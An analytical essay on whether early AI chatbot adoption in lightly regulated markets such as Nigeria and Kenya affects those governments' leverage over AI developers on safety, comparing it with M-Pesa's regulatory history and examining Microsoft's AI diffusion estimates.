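# How Early AI Adoption in Lightly Regulated Markets Affects Leverage over AI Safety

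## The argument in brief and the terms it uses

AI chatbots now reach people in many countries that have few binding rules on AI or lack the means to enforce the rules they have. Governments there often welcome the technology as a shortcut to development. The usual precedent is mobile money, especially Kenya's M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone that spread before Kenya had passed laws for it.

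Early adoption may also affect how much influence a government has over AI developers. A government may want a developer to test its model in a local language, or to block a kind of answer that does harm locally, while the developer is on another continent and deals mainly with other regulators. One argument holds that early adoption leaves such governments with less say over AI safety, while a rival argument, based on much the same facts, holds that it gives them more.

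### A health question in Hausa

Suppose a woman in Kano, the largest city in northern Nigeria, has a child with a fever. She opens AI Mode, the free chatbot inside Google Search, on her phone and asks in Hausa which medicine to give. Google added Hausa and Yorùbá to its AI search features in March 2026, and its own example was a student in Kano asking a question in Hausa, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: Google Rolls Out Hausa, Yorùbá AI Search Features* (2026). Nigerian parents already take health questions to chatbots. *In Nigeria, AI tools are changing how people access healthcare*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a mother of two who learned about immunisation from AwaDoc, a Nigerian WhatsApp chatbot.

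Google built the model that answers her, a custom version of Gemini, as TechCabal's *Google's AI search now works in Yoruba and Hausa for Nigerian users* reported. Google also distributes it through its own app and website, and chose the 13 African languages on offer based on how much people search in them, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Google rolls out AI support for Yorùbá, Hausa languages in Nigeria*. In other cases, different organisations build and distribute the model. The mobile operator MTN has announced plans to bring Microsoft's Copilot assistant to people across Africa. GovGuide Nigeria, a chatbot for information about government services that also works in Hausa, is a joint project of Meta, the communications ministry, a national AI centre and a local company, Publica AI. It runs on Meta's Llama models, as TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government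 information access* (2026) reported. A user with a complaint about one of GovGuide's answers would first have to work out which of the four organisations to contact.

It is harder to say who tested the answers in Hausa. Google may well have run its own checks, but Nigeria has no binding AI statute that would oblige the company to show them to anyone. Outside Google, one group has tested health answers in Hausa. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote matching English and Hausa questions on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis and put them to six models. They chose Hausa partly because they found it "effectively absent from safety evaluation". Two fluent Hausa speakers separately graded the answers against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. The group tested one Gemini model, using Google's programming interface. AI Mode is a different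 product and may have different instructions and filters, so the test bears on the woman's question only indirectly.

If the answer is dangerous, several Nigerian agencies have some claim to act, but none has clear authority. The food and drug regulator, NAFDAC, also covers medical devices, and nobody may import, sell or use medical software in Nigeria unless NAFDAC has registered it. Whether software counts as medical depends on its intended use, which NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024) define as the manufacturer's intent, as reflected in its specifications, instructions and other information. A general search chatbot that its maker does not offer for diagnosis or treatment probably does not count as medical software, even if many people use it for those purposes.

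The Nigeria Data Protection Commission could look into what Google does with the woman's personal data, but the quality of the medical advice may fall outside its remit. According to an opinion piece, allAfrica's *Nigeria: Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), the data protection law governs what happens to data, not what AI systems do with it. The government's IT agency, NITDA, has a code of practice for AI, but allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026) still described it as a draft in the autumn of 2026. A bill then before the National Assembly would go further by sorting AI systems into categories with different requirements and covering service providers inside or outside Nigeria. It had reached its third reading in July 2026, according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026).

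### How a chatbot is trained, guarded and delivered

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing. Most of that writing is in English and a few other large languages, so the model learns those best. The developer then turns the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. This stage includes safety training, which rewards the model for declining dangerous requests or answering them harmlessly. Someone has to decide what counts as safe. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a paper on Hausa, a judge marks an answer safe if it declines a dangerous request or gives harmless information, and unsafe if it offers dangerous advice or incites violence. The rubric adds local guidelines for topics that are sensitive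 in Hausa. After training, the developer can write safety instructions into the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's messages, as Anthropic does on claude.ai. It can also add a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and monitor accounts for misuse. The model usually stays on the developer's servers, so the woman's question travels over the mobile network to a data centre, often in another country, and only the answer comes back to her phone.

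A guardrail is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful output, such as safety training, a filter or monitoring of use. The word suggests refusals, which is misleading for health questions. As Oladimeji and colleagues point out, a person who asks how to treat a feverish child wants an answer, and the harm comes when that answer is fluent, confident and wrong. A model that refuses every request for a bomb recipe in Hausa could still give incorrect advice in Hausa about treating malaria.

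A developer that delivers its model from a server keeps control of it. Google can change the model's instructions or replace the whole model overnight for every user in Nigeria, and Nigerian officials have no copy to inspect. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model without the developer's involvement. Meta's Llama models, on which GovGuide runs, are open-weight. A local operator can add Hausa guardrails to such a model or remove the ones it came with, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Asking the developer for a fix therefore works much better for a hosted chatbot than for a model already on a clinic's laptop.

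### The five premises

The pessimistic argument goes as follows.

1. AI can leapfrog in poorer countries, as mobile money did.
2. It is spreading there faster than oversight capacity grows.
3. Guardrails are weaker in the languages that people there speak.
4. These markets have little safety leverage over AI developers.
5. So richer countries and the developers themselves set the safety norms, and early adoption fixes that pattern.

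"Poorer countries" means roughly the Global South, a loose grouping of lower- and middle-income countries. Each dataset defines the group differently, for example by income per person or by region, so a figure for the Global South means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries went through. Global Democracy Coalition's *Why AI Readiness for West African Civil Society Cannot Be Leapfrogged* gives the standard illustration: Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal did not need large networks of bank branches before people there could make digital payments. The African Union's AI strategy applies the idea to AI, which is meant to let the continent bypass traditional industrialisation, as Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026) describes it. The analogy is loose,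 because mobile money replaced bank branches, while it is not obvious what a health chatbot replaces. A clinic is hardly an earlier generation of the same technology, and a country that skips building clinics still lacks people to provide physical care, such as setting a broken leg.

The claim about speed compares two quantities that have no common unit. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, measured by the share of people who use it, growth in users or depth of use. Oversight capacity is the staff, money, technical access and legal reach that a state needs to find and correct harm from AI systems. The claim makes most sense as a statement about order, that harm arrives before anyone in the country can find it and have it corrected.

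A low-regulation market is a country where few binding rules on AI are enforced, either because the country has few or because it doesn't enforce the ones it has. Nigeria has examples of both. *NAFDAC Regulation of AI-Powered Medical Devices in Nigeria* (Ahanwa, 2026) reports that NAFDAC requires registration of medical software, but that neither its 2024 regulations nor its 2025 draft contains any provision specific to AI. Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act does cover AI, giving people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone. But the country's data protection commission says many organisations seem to ignore the requirement for a human, a practice it calls "quite notorious in credit scoring" (allAfrica, *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy*, 2026). A parliament can fix a lack of rules in one session, but enforcement takes inspectors, budgets and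 some hold over companies abroad, and a new statute may go unenforced too.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled examples for training or testing models, however many people speak it. Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak across northern Nigeria and the Sahel, is one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, covers only a handful of high-resource languages. Some of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages, so finding out how much weaker the guardrails are in Hausa requires tests in Hausa, not just evidence of how little work developers put into it.

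Safety leverage is the ability of a government, buyer or group to make an AI developer change its safeguards. The number of people in a country who use AI is often confused with the share who do. Suppose one country has 200 million people, of whom one in ten uses a chatbot, and another has 5 million, of whom six in ten do. The first has 20 million users and the second has 3 million, so losing the first would hurt a developer more. Diffusion is more thorough in the second country, which would suffer more if the service went away. The number of users is therefore a guide to a country's weight in the market, though a rough one, because a developer earns far more from some users than from others. The share of people who use AI is a better guide to how much the country depends on it.

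A safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or voluntary, about what developers should test, disclose or prevent. Norms can spread to countries that never agreed to them. In the Brussels effect, companies follow one large market's rules everywhere because that is cheaper than keeping separate versions of a product. A European rule might give the woman in Kano some protection this way, but Europeans would have decided what it requires, and thorough testing in French and German would not show whether a model is safe in Hausa.

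The last step of the argument claims that others set the norms today and, more ambitiously, that early adoption fixes this pattern. The first claim could be true only for now, because of who currently has the laboratories and the lawyers. For early adoption to fix the pattern, something has to make it harder to change later. The most likely mechanism is dependence. Once schools, banks and ministries have built their work around a foreign model, blocking it would do the country more harm, so the developer is less likely to believe a threat to do so. Africa Is a Country makes a related point about sovereignty, that declaring authority over AI does not give a state material control, especially while it relies on foreign cloud infrastructure and imported models.

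### The rival conclusion

Large user numbers could also give these countries more leverage. A developer that wants the next hundred million users needs their governments to keep the market open, and a government that buys AI for its own offices can write conditions into the contract. allAfrica urges Nigeria to be "a smart user" in this way, with the right to inspect the systems it pays for. Countries that share a language could demand this right together. Those who hold this view can also cite the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, which deal with the most advanced models and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, reflect the gap in multilingual testing, a concern of countries with many languages.

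The hopeful view is compatible with AI spreading ahead of oversight and with guardrails being weaker in Hausa. It differs from the pessimistic view on leverage. Adoption raises both what the developer would lose if a government shut it out and what the country would lose, but not necessarily at the same rate. If most users pay nothing and bring in little advertising, the developer loses little revenue by leaving, while the schools and clinics that rely on it cannot easily give it up. If the market is large and a competitor is ready to step in, the government is in the stronger position. Timing also matters, because a ministry that asks for Hausa test results before signing a contract can still choose another supplier, but may not be able to three years later.

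## Mobile money: how a market skipped a stage and when its rules came

### Why a latecomer may switch first

Mobile money counts as leapfrogging because Kenyans took it up without first getting bank branches. Economists have also used the word for a poorer country overtaking a richer one as a producer. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses a model to explain how Britain overtook the Netherlands, and the United States overtook Britain, even though experience should have kept the leader ahead.

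The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equally large workforces. Both can produce food and manufactured goods. A worker produces the same amount of food in either country, but produces more manufactured goods in a country with more experience of making them. That experience doesn't spread to the other country, because much practical knowledge passes between people who meet in person.

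Suppose that people everywhere spend 60% of their income on manufactures and 40% on food, and that Britain starts out making all the manufactures while America grows all the food. British workers then share 60% of the world's spending and American workers share 40%, so British wages are 1.5 times as high. (In general the ratio is μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the share that people spend on manufactures.) Now a new way of making manufactures comes along. With invented figures for output, the costs might look like this:

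| | Britain, daily wage 15 | America, daily wage 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old technique | 10 units per worker, 1.50 each | 5 units per worker, 2.00 each |
| New technique, no experience yet | 8 units per worker, 1.88 each | 8 units per worker, 1.25 each |

Switching to the new technique would raise a British factory's costs from 1.50 to 1.88 a unit, so it stays with the old one. An American factory can use the new technique to undercut it. American wages are two-thirds of British ones, so anything above 6.7 units per worker would be enough, even if the old technique produces more. The Americans then improve with practice, while the British have little left to learn about the old technique. If the British eventually reach 11 units per worker and the Americans 17, America makes all the manufactured goods and Britain grows the food.

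The British firms have good reason not to switch early. Brezis and colleagues assume that experience benefits the whole country and not just the firm that gains it, so a firm that switched early would bear the cost of learning while its rivals also benefited.

Leapfrogging of this kind requires a large wage gap and a new technique that looks worse to experienced producers at first but ends up much better. Experience with the old technique must also be of little use with the new one. AI doesn't fit these conditions well. Companies in rich countries didn't dismiss language models as worse than what they had, and American firms that already led in software and cloud computing were among the first to build large ones, so their experience was probably useful. The leapfrogging model therefore gives little reason to expect poorer countries to overtake richer ones as makers of AI.

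Premise 1 is mostly about using AI, though, and a simpler argument about latecomers applies to users. Soete (1985), in *International diffusion of technology, industrial development and technological leapfrogging*, had already connected leapfrogging with industrial development. On this view, a country that never paid for the previous system can skip that expense and invest directly in the next one. Its people also have less reason to stick with what they have. Suri and Jack noted in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that the operators Vodacom and MTN closed their mobile money services in South Africa, where bank accounts were common and the services were expensive to run. In Kenya, by contrast, only 19% of people had a bank account in 2006, and there were 1.5 bank branches for every 100,000 people, but more than half had a phone or could borrow one from family or friends,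 according to Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010).

### M-Pesa and the Central Bank of Kenya

Vodafone, a British mobile operator, and its Kenyan affiliate, Safaricom, first piloted M-Pesa as a way to pay out and repay small loans. The British government's aid department had given Vodafone one million pounds to develop financial services by phone in East Africa, according to *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* by Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere. The companies had trouble connecting the service to the lenders' systems and turned instead to money transfers, which large numbers of Kenyans were already sending from the cities to relatives in the countryside. Most people sent the money with a friend or family member, and many used a bus company.

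The service depends on agents, often small shops, that swap cash for electronic money and back. Suppose an agent in Nairobi pays 10,000 shillings into a bank account and receives 10,000 shillings of electronic money, known as float. A customer hands the agent 1,000 shillings in cash, and the agent transfers 1,000 of the float to the customer's phone. The customer sends it by text message to her mother, who exchanges it for cash with an agent in her village. Ignoring fees, the bank account still contains 10,000 shillings, and the electronic money still adds up to 10,000. The Nairobi agent has 9,000 of it and the village agent has gained 1,000.

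That bank account is a trust, which an independent trustee controls for the benefit of customers and agents. Safaricom therefore cannot spend or lend the money, and its creditors could not claim it if the company went bankrupt. As the balance grew, the trustee spread it across several banks to limit the damage if one failed (Muthiora, 2015, *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya*). M-Pesa let Kenyans manage without a nearby branch, but it still relied on banks to hold the trust money and to supply agents with cash from their branches.

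Safaricom approached the Central Bank of Kenya in August 2006, and the central bank had to decide whether the company's mobile money service was banking, which only licensed institutions could do. Its lawyers concluded in January 2007 that it was not, because customers kept control of their money, nobody lent it out, and neither customers nor Safaricom earned interest on it. The central bank also had a general mandate over payment systems, but nobody had tested how far it applied beyond banks. Parliament was not treating a draft payments law as a priority.

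The central bank was at first willing to let M-Pesa launch and to apply the new law once it passed. Safaricom and Vodafone had invested heavily and wanted more certainty, so in February 2007 the acting governor gave them a short letter of no objection. The letter required Safaricom to protect customers against fraud and loss, guard against money laundering, and keep records for the authorities. M-Pesa launched the following month with limits on the size of transfers and balances, and Safaricom had to send the central bank monthly figures.

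| Date | Customers | Agents | Rules in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2007 | 175,000 | 577 | Letter of no objection |
| September 2008 | 4 million | 4,230 | Letter of no objection |
| November 2009 | 8.5 million | Over 12,000 | Letter of no objection |
| March 2014 | 26.2 million accounts, all mobile money services | 116,196 | Payments law, but no regulations under it yet |

Banks complained that Safaricom was taking their business without taking on their obligations. In December 2008 the finance minister, John Michuki, ordered an audit, telling reporters, "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well." The central bank already had a technical review and a survey of more than 3,000 users. It also checked whether people were using M-Pesa as a savings account, which would have made it look more like a bank. It found that only 1.6% of accounts had been inactive for more than 30 days.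 The government cleared the service in January 2009.

The National Payment System Act of 2011 gave the central bank clear authority over companies such as Safaricom. The detailed rules came on 1 August 2014, more than seven years after the launch. Kenya Gazette's *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (2014) requires a company to get the central bank's authorisation before it starts operating. A mobile operator also needs a current telecoms licence, and the central bank vets the trustees. If the central bank revokes an authorisation, it takes control of the business so that customers get their money back, and it can recover any shortfall in the trust from the trustees. Many of these rules wrote existing practice into law.

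Supervision of M-Pesa began before the first customer signed up, though legislation came late, so the usual story that M-Pesa spread first and the rules came later is only half right. The published accounts of that supervision are rather favourable, since the Alliance for Financial Inclusion wrote its case study with the central bank and Muthiora wrote for GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. The consultancy that judged M-Pesa's systems safe had also developed the software. Still, the letter, the trust and the monthly figures did constrain Safaricom, which accepted them while M-Pesa had no customers to lose.

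### What mobile money did for households

By 2016 at least one person in 96% of Kenyan households used mobile money, which left researchers with almost nobody to compare them with. Suri and Jack got around this by looking at how close people lived to agents. They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned several times up to 2014. For each household they counted the change in the number of agents within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010, then checked whether households that had gained more agents were better off in 2014. Their basic equation was

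y = a + b·ΔA + controls + location effect + error

where y is an outcome such as consumption, ΔA is the change in the number of nearby agents, and b is the effect of one more agent. The location effect means that they compared households with others in the same small administrative area.

Households headed by women benefited most. Those that gained six agents consumed about 18.5% more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower (the rate for the whole sample was 43.3%). The effects for households headed by men were much smaller, and in one version of the analysis their consumption appeared to grow slightly less where the number of agents grew. Suri and Jack estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households nationwide, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty and had led 185,000 women to make business or retail their main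 occupation.

Development agencies have quoted the 194,000 figure widely, but Bateman and colleagues think it is badly wrong. They argue that agents set up where people were already getting richer. Suri and Jack had anticipated this objection and found, using data from before the launch, that areas that later gained many agents had not been consuming more than others. They also left out agents who arrived after 2010, when companies may have been choosing locations more strategically. Some doubt remains because nobody assigned agents at random, but Bateman and colleagues go too far when they write that the study had no control group, since households with fewer new agents served as the comparison.

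Their point about displacement is harder to answer. If a woman uses M-Pesa to open a stall and takes half her customers from the stall next door, her household gains that income at her neighbour's expense. A comparison of households within one area would count the widening gap between them as a benefit, although that shift in income made the area no richer. Bateman and colleagues also say that the study ignored businesses that failed, citing a Kenyan survey in which almost 46% of small firms closed within a year. This matters less for the consumption figures, because if a household's stall had closed by 2014, its consumption would still be counted, provided the researchers could find the household. Outside Nairobi they could not find 35% of the original households, and they had dropped Nairobi after 2011. The results on consumption and poverty held when they looked only at villages where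 fewer households had gone missing.

Bateman and colleagues also point out that the study's funders, the Gates Foundation and Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, promote digital finance. That is a reason to check the study carefully, but it doesn't show a mistake in it. There is stronger evidence for a more modest benefit, that mobile money lets relatives and friends send help quickly when someone falls ill or loses income. Aron found the evidence for this kind of risk-sharing convincing in her review of the research, *Mobile money and the economy*. I would trust that finding much more than the estimate of 194,000.

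Kenya is also an unusually successful case. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 only 10% of adults in developing economies, and 33% in sub-Saharan Africa, had a mobile money account. Predicting that AI will spread as mobile money did in Kenya means extrapolating from the best result.

### Loans by app

M-Pesa also made lending easy. In the early 2010s Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that people open and use through M-Pesa. By the time Bateman and colleagues wrote, it had more than 15 million accounts in a country of 50 million people. M-Shwari had a licensed bank behind it, but many later lenders with their own apps did not. A company that lends only its own money takes no deposits, so these lenders seem to have fallen outside the Banking Act's definition of banking, much as M-Pesa had. Unlike Safaricom,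 they had no letter from the central bank setting conditions.

The complaints were about high costs, unethical debt collection and misuse of personal data, as Owuor (2025) reported in *Central Bank licenses 42 more digital credit providers*. Bateman and colleagues add gambling, since a borrower can take out a loan on a phone and move it to a betting site within minutes. They blame M-Pesa for much of Kenya's growing debt problem. M-Pesa made instant loans practical, but that alone doesn't show how many borrowers ended up worse off.

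Reuters reported in May 2018 that Kenya was moving to regulate what it called a lending craze. Licensing began almost four years later, in March 2022, after widespread complaints led Parliament to put digital lenders under the central bank (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). At the end of the six-month application window, the central bank had licensed 10 of 288 applicants and told lenders that had not applied to "cease and desist" (Central Banking, *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to ‘cease and desist’*). By the end of September 2026, 281 lenders had licenses (Ngugi, *CBK Licenses 29 New Digital Lenders, Bringing Total to 281*, 2026), about a third of the more than 800 applications the central bank had counted (Central Bank of Kenya, *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers*, 2026).

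Kenya's licensed digital lenders had made 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings by May 2026, according to Kipkemoi's *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders* (2026). That is an average of about 18,000 shillings, or roughly $140, per loan. Outstanding digital loans doubled in the year to June 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026).

The same central bank handled both M-Pesa and the app lenders, so incompetence is a poor explanation for the difference. Safaricom went to the central bank before launching M-Pesa because it wanted legal certainty for a large investment. A small lender could start lending through an app on another company's payment network, and until 2022 it had no licence to apply for.

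### Payment systems with public rules from the start

Brazil and India took another route. Brazil's central bank built an instant payment system, Pix, launched it in November 2020, and required the larger banks and payment companies to offer it. Because the central bank also writes the rules, it could change a safeguard for every participating bank and app at once. When criminals began forcing victims to transfer money by Pix, it set a default limit in 2021 of 1,000 reais on transfers between individuals at night.

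India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) launched in 2016. It is run by the National Payments Corporation of India, a non-profit company owned by banks and overseen by the Reserve Bank of India. Private apps connect to it and follow its rules. Two of them, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, came to handle most of the payments. In 2020 the operator announced a 30% cap on each app's share of the volume, but then postponed enforcing it. By then, enforcement would have meant turning away customers of the two most popular apps. Public control of the network makes it easier to set technical and safety rules, but a popular foreign app can still be hard to restrain.

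No government has comparable leverage over the chatbots on most of its citizens' phones. A ministry can commission its own chatbot, as Nigeria did with GovGuide, but people can still use Google's or OpenAI's, which the rules for the ministry's product don't cover.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

M-Pesa's early supervision worked partly because Safaricom needed a licence in Kenya. The telecoms regulator could have withdrawn it, and the central bank could have refused the letter. Vodafone held 40% of Safaricom in 2018 and the Kenyan government 35%, but foreign ownership was not much of an obstacle because the masts, the agents and the trust account were all in Kenya. An AI developer needs none of these things to serve users in Kano or Nairobi. Regulators have somewhat more leverage when a local operator distributes the chatbot. MTN, which plans to offer Microsoft's Copilot, needs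 telecoms licences in the countries where it operates, so a regulator could make it warn users, pass on complaints or drop a feature. But MTN could not retrain the model, and users could still reach other chatbots through a browser.

The central bank could also monitor M-Pesa. Every transfer had an amount, a time, a sender and a recipient, and the electronic money had to match the cash in the trust account each day. When officials worried that people were saving with M-Pesa, they could ask for figures and get them. A health regulator can't monitor a hosted chatbot this way, because the conversations are on the developer's servers. Even a full set of logs would be less useful than a payments ledger, since someone who knows both Hausa and medicine would have to judge whether each answer was right, and reading people's health questions raises privacy problems. A developer could still report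 totals by country and language, or the results of tests on a sample of answers. If a clinic ran an open-weight model on its own computer, the developer would have no logs to share.

M-Pesa did only one thing at first, so it had few risks: fraud, money laundering, technical failure and loss of customers' cash. Safaricom asked the central bank each time it wanted to add a service, such as salaries, school fees or transfers from abroad. A general chatbot, by contrast, gives medical, legal and financial advice from its first day, and people can find a new use for it whenever they ask a new kind of question. AwaDoc, the WhatsApp health chatbot, is closer to M-Pesa because its purpose is narrower, and a health regulator could reasonably demand test results for a list of common illnesses before it launches.

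Mobile money and AI chatbots may differ most in which failures users notice. If 1,000 shillings fail to arrive, the sender and the recipient both know by the evening and can complain. In the 2008 survey, M-Pesa users reported attempted fraud, network trouble and agents who had run out of cash, all of which they could see for themselves. They could not see whether the trust account was fully funded, so the central bank's checks mattered most there. A mother who asks a chatbot what dose to give her feverish child doesn't know the right one, so she can't easily tell if the answer is wrong. If the child gets worse, she may well blame the fever. Complaints would then be a poor measure of the harm, and a developer could sincerely say that it had received very few.

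Regulators may be slow to act even when people notice harm and complain. Kenyan borrowers knew when debt collectors were harassing them, but licensing of app lenders still took years. App lending is probably the better precedent for general chatbots, which also reach users over existing networks without a regulator's approval. Chatbots' mistakes are harder for users to spot than harassment.

Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form than its supporters usually give it. M-Pesa is good evidence that a service can spread quickly where an older one never reached most people. But it had a supervisor, a protected pool of money and limits on its use from the start, so it is poor evidence that a country can let AI spread and write the rules afterwards with little harm. A regulator could copy some of these safeguards without waiting for an AI law. Kenyan authorities still use letters of no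 objection and have extended the practice to virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*. Such a letter could suit a local company that wants to launch a health chatbot and needs to reassure its investors, but Google has no similar reason to ask for one.

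## How far AI has spread in poorer countries, and by what routes

The claim that AI is leapfrogging in the Global South can mean that a large share of people there use it, that most of the world's users live there, that use is growing faster than in rich countries, or that people have come to rely on it. Each of these can be true without the others. By Microsoft's estimates, India has more AI users than Western Europe, but more than four in five working-age Indians do not use AI.

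### The share of people who use AI

Microsoft publishes the most widely quoted comparison, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The latest edition covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the table below, figures up to early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter come from a September 2026 report by the Thai news site RYT9. The last column is the Northern share divided by the Southern share.

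| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown at every date. In May 2026 Microsoft described adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North, because the share there had risen by 2.8 points, against 1.3 in the South. But the North started from a higher level. Over the whole period the number of users per hundred people rose by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South has fallen only slightly further behind in relative terms. If the South kept growing at this rate, it would reach the North's current share in about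 three years.

### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft can see which AI websites people visit on Windows computers, unless they opt out of sharing that data. It has to estimate the rest, including everything people do on phones. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × adjustment for phones

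If 20% of a country's Windows users use AI and the computer factor is 0.3, then 6% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones account for 1.5 times as much of the country's web traffic as computers do, Microsoft assumes that 9% use AI on a phone. It adds the two figures and subtracts an estimate of the people who do both (6% of 9%, or about 0.5%), which gives 14.5%.

That overlap is correct only if computer owners are no more likely than other people to use AI on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that computer owners probably are more likely to, and say the total may therefore be slightly too high. But the error could be more than slight. If everyone in the example who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the true share would be 9%.

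The computer factor is also only a rough stand-in for ownership. The researchers rescale it so that the country with the fewest computers per person gets 0.1 instead of a value near zero, because they say estimates for such countries could otherwise be unrealistically low. The choice is defensible, but it means that some of the measured use in the poorest countries comes from an assumption.

For many countries, Microsoft has too little data to make a separate estimate and uses a regional average instead. Nigeria's 10.1% for early 2026 is one of these averages, not a measurement of Nigeria itself. Ghana, Niger, Mali and eight other West African countries have the same figure, although income per person in Nigeria is more than twice that in Niger. Kenya has its own estimate, 8.7%.

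The 90-minute threshold in Microsoft's technical paper appears to apply to time on the Microsoft product being monitored, not time on AI services. Misra and colleagues explain that people who rarely use the product would lower the AI figures, which makes sense only if those people would otherwise count as non-users of AI. AIport's newsletter article *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility* therefore goes too far when it objects that Microsoft counts only people who spend at least 90 minutes a month on AI services.

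AIport makes a stronger case that Microsoft's data misses some AI use. Microsoft tracks ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the website for Meta's assistant, among other services, but not WhatsApp, where many people use the same assistant. It also leaves out Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot made by ByteDance. Someone who has only a phone and uses only a chatbot inside WhatsApp would affect the estimate only through assumptions about people with computers. These gaps make the figures too low in some places. But computer owners are usually richer and better educated than their neighbours, and their habits could make the figures too high in others.

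Estimates of AI use in the same country can differ widely. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, contrasts Microsoft's estimate of 8.7% for Kenya with a survey in which 97.5% of online adults had used an AI tool in the past month. Part of the gap arises because the survey covers only people who are online. Microsoft's data imply that only about 36% of Kenyans are, so 97.5% of them would be about 35% of the population, which is still four times Microsoft's estimate. The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers online surveys and from what counts as an AI tool, since a question about any AI tool can pick up occasional use and features inside other apps. Neither figure is a good guide to how many Kenyans regularly ask a chatbot for advice.

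### Where most users live

The Microsoft figures also make it possible to work out where the world's users live. Let *n* be the North's share of working-age people. The world rate has to be the average of the two groups, weighted by population:

28.8*n* + 16.2(1 − *n*) = 18.8

This gives *n* = 2.6 ÷ 12.6, or about 21%. The North's share of users is then 0.21 × 28.8 ÷ 18.8, or roughly 32%. The other 68% or so live in the Global South, even though a person there is much less likely to use AI. The same calculation gives about 69% for the first half of 2025, so this is not a recent shift.

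The result depends heavily on whether Microsoft counts China in the North or the South. RYT9 describes the North as wealthy industrial countries such as the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand, and the South as developing countries in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia. It does not mention China, but the figures show that China cannot be in the North. Misra and colleagues estimated that China had 195 million users at a rate of 20%, which implies about 975 million working-age people. The North has a fifth of the world's roughly 5.3 billion working-age people, or a little over a billion, so China would make up nearly all of it. Even if everyone else in the North used AI, they could not raise the average from China's 16.4% to 27.5%.

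China must therefore be in the South, and on that basis the world's users split roughly as follows. The shares of people who use AI come from Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, except in the row for other Southern countries, which was calculated by subtracting the other rows from the total. The population figures are approximate.

| | Working-age people | Share using AI | Users | Share of all users |
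| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global North | 1.05 billion | 27.5% | 290 million | 31% |
| China | 0.98 billion | 16.4% | 160 million | 17% |
| India | 0.99 billion | 17.6% | 170 million | 18% |
| Rest of the Global South | 2.28 billion | 14% | 320 million | 34% |

China's own statistics would change this a good deal. AIport cites an official figure of 36.5% of the population for 2025, or more than 500 million people, about three times Microsoft's estimate. The two are not fully comparable, because Microsoft counts only people of working age. But Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that their data on China are limited, and their figures for China look odd. Their technical paper shows use there reaching 20% after the chatbot DeepSeek took off in early 2025, while their later series puts it at about 16% for three periods in a row. If the official count is right, China alone has about 40%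 of the world's users and the South has more than three quarters.

It makes more sense, though, to leave China out of an argument about influence over American developers, because people there mostly use Chinese chatbots, which Beijing already has its own means of controlling. Without China, the South still has about half of the world's users by Microsoft's figures, but they live in well over a hundred countries with separate governments. Only India has a user base on the scale of China's.

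### Income, internet access and language

Richer countries generally use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per person and the share of people using AI, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found in its own data that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would have about 1.6 times as much use, and one ten times as rich about five times as much.

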